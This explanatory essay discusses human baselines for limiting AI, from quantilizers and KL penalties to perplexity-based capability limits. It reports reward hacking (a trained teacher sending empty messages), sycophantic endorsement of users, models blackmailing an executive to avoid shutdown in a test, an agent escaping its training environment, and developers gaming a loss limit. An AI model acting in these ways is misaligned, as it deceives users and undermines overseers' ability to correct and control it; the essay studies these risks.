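A quantilizer limits the chance of a disaster to a multiple of the human rate, but people often don't know that rate. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million recorded actions without a disaster to be confident that people cause one less than once in a million actions. A company with only 10,000 clean records could be confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the multiple is 100, so the company's system might cause a disaster in up to 3 of every 100 actions.

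Even a well-measured rate can give a weak limit. The SHRP 2 recordings of volunteers' everyday driving contain 112 crashes of the most severe kind in about 5.5 million trips, or one in 49,000. If a car drove every trip the way people drive on their quickest 1 per cent of trips, the guarantee would allow 100 times that rate, or one severe crash in 490 trips. At two trips a day, that is one every eight months, compared with one every 67 years for the volunteers.

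The car would do that badly only if every severe crash happened on one of the quickest trips. A car scored on smoothness would probably crash less than people do, while one scored on journey time would favour speeding. The actual crash rate therefore depends heavily on whether the score rewards the behaviour that causes crashes. But a designer who already knew that would have less need for a guarantee that holds for any kind of harm.

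### Ordinary steps in an extraordinary plan

A person could have made any one of AlphaStar's clicks in a battle, but no person could have made all of them in the time. Similarly, steps that each look safe can combine into a harmful plan. An AI system that manages a company's accounts might empty an account through a long series of payments, each of a size and kind that an accountant makes every day.

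Quantilizing each step separately doesn't prevent this. Suppose someone faces 20 decisions in a row, each with two options that people choose equally often, and one sequence of choices is disastrous. People would complete that sequence about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Even with q = 0.5, a cautious setting that at most doubles the probability of each choice, a quantilizer would be certain to complete it if the score favoured the disastrous option at every step, because the probability would double 20 times.

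According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the harms add up, as harms from unrelated mistakes do, the total is still at most 1/q times the human total, so the guarantee fails only for harms that come from the combination of actions.

Applying the method to whole plans instead of single steps restores the guarantee. However, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that plans a year's work is roughly picking the best of 100 plans that people might have followed for that year, which is a small improvement for a year containing thousands of decisions. The method also requires estimating how often people follow each plan, and few organisations have enough records to do that.

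### Many copies of one system

A company may run thousands of copies of an AI system. If 100,000 copies each take one action a day, and each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, they will cause harm about ten times a day. If 100,000 people each took one action a day with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, they would cause harm about once every ten days.

The copies may also fail together. Suppose the company saves money by generating one answer and using it everywhere. The average is still ten harms a day, but now 100,000 happen on one day, about once every 27 years. A bank that could correct ten wrong payments a day might not survive 100,000 at once. Waymo's cars failed together in the San Francisco power cut, but people rarely all fail in the same way at once.

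Making each copy draw its own action at random would spread out this kind of harm, unless all the copies relied on the same mistaken estimate of what people do.

### Imitating people in unfamiliar situations

These calculations all assume that the designers know how often people take each action. In practice, they have to estimate this by training a model to imitate people. DeepMind trained such a model for AlphaStar on recorded games, then penalised later versions of the program for departing from it. Vinyals and colleagues think this human influence explains why the program didn't seem to exploit abilities that people lack, such as selecting units anywhere on the map.

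Developers of language models use a similar penalty. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, such as high ratings from users. To stop it from earning the reward in bizarre ways, they penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the new system takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the original model would. If the original model would take an action one time in a thousand and the new system always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

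A limit on this KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does, because it limits how unusual the system's behaviour is on average, whereas a quantilizer limits every action separately. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. But another system with a divergence of 4.6 could take a one-in-a-million action 38 per cent of the time, since 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln 0.62 is about 4.6. The quantilizer could take it at most 0.01 per cent of the time.

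Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem, which is that the penalty keeps the system close to a model of people and not to people themselves. Their argument goes as follows:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take.
2. It is especially reluctant to rule out simple patterns of behaviour.
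3. The behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward is often simple to describe, for instance "take control of the reward and set it to the maximum".
4. So a system trained for reward can switch to that behaviour at a small cost in divergence.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. After an event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest reward and diverges from the imitator by at most a fixed amount. That amount depends on the length of the computer program needed to describe the event and the reward, but not otherwise on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data helps only as simple events occur and stop being new, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions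 despite enormous datasets.

A quantilizer that relies on such an imitator has the same weakness. If people would never take an action but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it one time in 100.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher that earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They allowed the teacher a divergence of 10 or 20 over the whole conversation, and raised this limit gradually to that level during training.

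The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, reliably giving half a point. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, and continuing the pattern added almost none. With the larger allowance, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation.

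A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the system stayed within its limit relative to the model but exceeded that limit relative to people. A separate language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85 per cent of transcript pairs with the smaller allowance and 89 per cent with the larger.

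The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but the reward was not what made it simple, so the experiment did not test the link between high reward and simplicity. Mixtral is also weak by current standards. A better imitator would presumably give less probability to a silent teacher, although the proof suggests that some other simple behaviour would remain available.

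*MONA* (2025), a paper about AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards over many steps, raises similar doubts. It lists penalties for leaving a safe starting policy as suitable for low-risk settings, but objects that the measured distance is unrelated to risk and that the penalty is hard to tune. Changing the teacher's line spacing, for example, increased the measured distance but harmed nobody. The paper's objection to quantilizers is that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

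### An imitator that asks for help

One reply is to build an imitator that stops when it can't predict what a person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps several plausible models of the same person. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

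Suppose there are two actions and two models. If one model gives the actions probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and the other gives 50 and 50, the imitator takes the first action 50 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, and asks for help the remaining 10 per cent. In an unfamiliar situation, the models might disagree much more, with one giving 90 and 10 per cent and the other 10 and 90. The imitator would then take each action 10 per cent of the time and ask for help 80 per cent of the time.

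If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. A penalty measured from it is then at least as strict as one measured from the real person, and a system can't take an action the person would never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rare over time. In a toy simulation, their imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 490 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and in 20 runs no client left.

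Nobody knows how to run this method at the scale of a modern language model, because it has to keep track of too many possible models. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method also requires time to ask for help, which a company's accounting system has but a car with half a second to brake does not.

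### The median, the tail and careful people

The complaints example shows the drawback of a limit near the middle of human behaviour. A system confined to approaches that at least a tenth of employees use would answer the easy complaints first and score 60. It would never write the template, which scores 80 and harms nobody. But a system allowed to do anything an employee has ever done would delete the backlog.

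A cut-off between these extremes works well in the example. If the company rules out anything that fewer than 1 per cent of employees do, the system writes the template every time. Percentile speed limits rest on similar reasoning. But the company's cut-off works only because the harmful actions happen to be rarer than the useful one. A cut-off like this would not stop a system from copying a common fault, such as speeding, and would rule out a brilliant idea that only one employee in a thousand has.

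A designer can also change whose behaviour the system learns from. DeepMind trained AlphaStar's imitator on games by the top 22 per cent of players, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger ones. A designer concerned with safety could similarly record careful people. If careful employees delete the backlog a tenth as often as typical ones, a quantilizer based on them can use a q one tenth as large with the same limit on deletions, and so choose from better actions. But there are fewer careful people to record, so their rare mistakes are harder to measure, and a model trained on fewer recordings will encounter more situations that its training data doesn't cover.

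## Human conduct and human ability as limits for AI systems

When AI developers write rules of conduct for their models, they already choose whose behaviour the models should resemble. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed also restricting how far AI may surpass human ability.

### Which person the rules describe

In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to consider what "a highly ethical, conscientious, and effective professional" would do in its position. Like the careful and competent driver of British law, this professional is an imagined person whose standard real people often fail to meet.

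Anthropic asks Claude to start from the standard of a human professional and adjust for the ways its position differs. Claude often can't check who a client is or consult a colleague, as a professional usually can. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so if a false story about a lost prescription works once, it will probably work for everyone who tells it. The adjusted standard can therefore be stricter than the human one.

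Anthropic openly holds Claude to a higher standard of honesty than custom does. Many people think it kind to say they love a present they dislike, but Claude should not tell even white lies like that. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The mean was 1.65, but 60 per cent said they had told none, so the median was zero. About 5 per cent told nearly half of the lies, so a small group raised the mean, as with crashes. If the answers were honest, most Americans meet Claude's standard on any one day, but few could meet it every day for a year, as Claude is expected to.

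OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and adds harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In this approach, people mainly supply the aims. That leaves open how a good person would pursue them, a question Anthropic uses its imagined professional to answer.

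Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 relies more on fixed rules. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A human baseline would be too lax for Microsoft on both points, because nobody expects an employee to accept being switched off, and a conscientious employee sometimes bends a pointless rule to get a job done. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

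### Flattery

The choice between typical and exemplary people as the standard matters most where ordinary conduct is lax. Flattery is one example, since many people flatter their friends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. If people endorsed 40 actions in a hundred, for example, the models would endorse about 60.

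Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in about half of them. The human figure for these posts is zero only because the researchers selected them by the forum's verdict. A reader chosen at random would have sided with some of the writers, so a fair comparison would show a smaller gap between the models and people.

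Strangers on a forum also have little reason to be kind. A friend would probably endorse more of these actions, and a good counsellor might endorse fewer than the friend while being gentler than the strangers. Anthropic's standard implies that the counsellor is the better comparison, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure counsellors' responses.

In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings is therefore likely to move it further from how people behave, even though people supply the ratings.

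Changing a model's instructions can reduce the problem. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) told models to write down who had a stake in a decision, what each option would lead to and what remained uncertain before choosing. On a flattery benchmark by Cheng and others, models given these instructions validated users less often than models told only to think step by step. In a separate set of 100 everyday dilemmas, the share of answers that named at most one affected person fell from 15 to 31 per cent, depending on the model, to about 1 per cent or less. So a comparison between people and a model also depends on the prompt.

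### Blackmail without a human comparison

The best-known figure for misconduct by AI models comes from Lynch and colleagues (2025), who reported blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent in *Agentic Misalignment*. In their test, a model managing email at an invented company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several leading models of the time threatened in most runs to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

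No published study appears to have tested people in the model's role, so it is hard to tell how much of the behaviour came from the models and how much from the story, which left few other ways to avoid the shutdown. If 50 out of 100 volunteers in that role had sent the threat, a model that sent it 96 per cent of the time would have done so about twice as often as people, and the scenario would explain much of the result. If only one volunteer had sent it, the model would be the main cause.

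Such a study would be difficult to interpret, however. A person whom the company replaces loses a job, which is a different threat from deletion. Nearly all volunteers would also know that the situation was a test and that nobody could get hurt, and a few might send the threat just to see what happened. Whether the situation seems real matters for models too. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was a test.

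Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI models on a milder kind of wrongdoing in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants instructed an agent, either a person or an AI model, to report die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more money. When the instructions were to cheat outright, the models were much more likely than the people to obey. This suggests that models can be worse than ordinary people at refusing dishonest instructions, but obeying such an instruction is different from resorting to blackmail unprompted.

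Someone who wants to hold AI systems to an exemplary standard doesn't need to know how often people would resort to blackmail in the same situation. A professional who threatened to reveal a colleague's affair to keep a job would fail that standard even if most people would do the same. Human results would still help researchers find out why models resorted to blackmail. The lack of a human rate is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to keep AI systems within the ordinary human range, because they can't tell whether a model that blackmails people in 1 per cent of runs is within that range.

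### The proposal to limit ability

A model could meet all these standards of conduct and still be far more capable than the people in charge of it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman describe limits on capability as necessary to preserve people's control over their own future.

In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) quotes their two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

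The limits would apply even to an AI system that wanted what people want. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This differs from the usual argument for limits on cars. People don't object to an automated car merely because it drives much better than any person, since its passengers can still tell it where to go and judge whether it got there.

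Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, because they can keep rising. This criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises only after a developer has demonstrated its safeguards could delay a dangerous model for years. It is a fairer criticism of the current proposal because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it and what would happen to developers that did not. Altman and Brockman do say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, even though the pause set the company back against competitors.

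### Perplexity

As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token from those before it. To calculate its perplexity, a tester gives it text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

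perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

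Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure and published his company's results a week before Altman and Brockman's essay. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence of AI systems comes from training them to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text, and that the many other methods developers use mostly harness it.

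OpenAI's test uses the company's own source code as its text, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

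Loss is a single number with practical advantages as a limit. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, and it may indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

However, the number alone doesn't show which abilities to expect. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set a limit at 0.70 would be guessing what a model at that level could do.

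thezvi also warns that companies' figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but OpenAI is unlikely to hand its source code to competitors.

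### How well people predict text

A limit "relative to people" requires measuring people, and researchers measured how well people predict text long before language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess a passage one letter at a time, trying again until each letter was right. When the person could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right about 80 per cent of the time. From the number of guesses, Shannon estimated that each letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, a perplexity of 1.5 to 2.5 per letter.

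Counting guesses doesn't show how confident the person was, so Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next letter. The size of each bet showed the probability they gave that letter. The resulting estimate was about 1.3 bits per letter, at the top of Shannon's range.

Shannon's human figures are similar to OpenAI's 2.1, but his are per letter of English and OpenAI's is per token of computer code. At 1.3 bits a letter, a five-letter word carries 6.5 bits, which is a perplexity of about 90 per word.

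*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models guess the next token of ordinary web text. People were right about 30 per cent of the time, and the largest version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right about half the time. In a second test, which estimated perplexity, people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

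A limit that forbade AI to predict text better than people would have ruled out GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was much worse than an ordinary adult at most intellectual work. Models are better at this task because pretraining trains them only to predict the next word, which people seldom need to do exactly. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can be used to rank models, but "20 per cent better than human perplexity" would not describe anything Altman and Brockman are worried about.

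OpenAI chose its own source code as the text, so a human baseline would depend heavily on who was tested. Most adults would understand almost none of the code, a professional programmer would do better, and the engineer who wrote a file would probably do best. An outsider couldn't run the test, because the code is private.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its models' losses and published Anthropic's in return. He wants to prevent AI systems from building ever stronger successors without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

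Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that uses rewards. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability index combines results from many benchmarks. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
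|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training. The evaluation group METR calculated that loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a similar acceleration in the capability index, so past data don't give a stable way to convert between loss and capability.

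Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. By changing how they end pretraining, for example, they could raise a model's loss from 0.69 to 0.71 and comply with a limit that bars losses below 0.70, with little or no harm to the finished product. Customers never see the loss, so the company loses nothing by this. To look worse on a capability index, a company must either sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

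The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a mistake in how a task gives rewards can teach a model to maximise reward instead of doing what its developers want. As evidence, he gives scores for misaligned behaviour in automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better.

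This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits, because it covers only four models, and the one with the best score also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test. Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan replies that the AI systems that monitor them will improve too.

The first objection is the strongest because it rests on models that people have used and tested. It rules out using loss as the only limit, but loss could still be one of several. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Both companies have also promised to admit independent evaluators, who could test models before release. This matters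 because Anthropic's best internal model is well ahead of anything it sells. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Whose ability the limit would start from

Kaplan's index also lacks a human baseline. It ranks AI models against one another, so a score of 186 doesn't show how far a model is above a person. McCaslin and colleagues mention a similar gap in reports by companies, which sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were. This omission makes a report less helpful, but a limit on AI relative to people can't work unless it specifies how expert those people are.

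The median adult is the easiest baseline to measure, but models passed that level in many subjects years ago, so a limit close to it would forbid systems that millions of people already use. The best expert in each field would be a looser baseline, but AI has already passed it in parts of mathematics by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. The same model may still be worse than an ordinary office worker at some everyday tasks, so how far it exceeds people depends on the ability being measured. A developer could average across abilities, but a model might become dangerous through one ability while its average stayed low.

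Altman adds that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow". If those capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, better AI raises its own limit, much as faster traffic can raise a speed limit. As on the roads, the limit would eventually settle if each gain in AI produced a smaller gain in what people can do with it, but would keep rising if the gains were equal.

Altman and Brockman's suggestion for the first threshold avoids some of this. According to Constantin, they want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The human baseline is then the overseer's ability to notice when a model does something wrong. A developer could measure this by planting faults in a model's work and counting how many the overseers find. The result would still depend on whether the developer tested a typical employee with an hour, a specialist with a week, or a team using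 AI monitors that it also has to trust.
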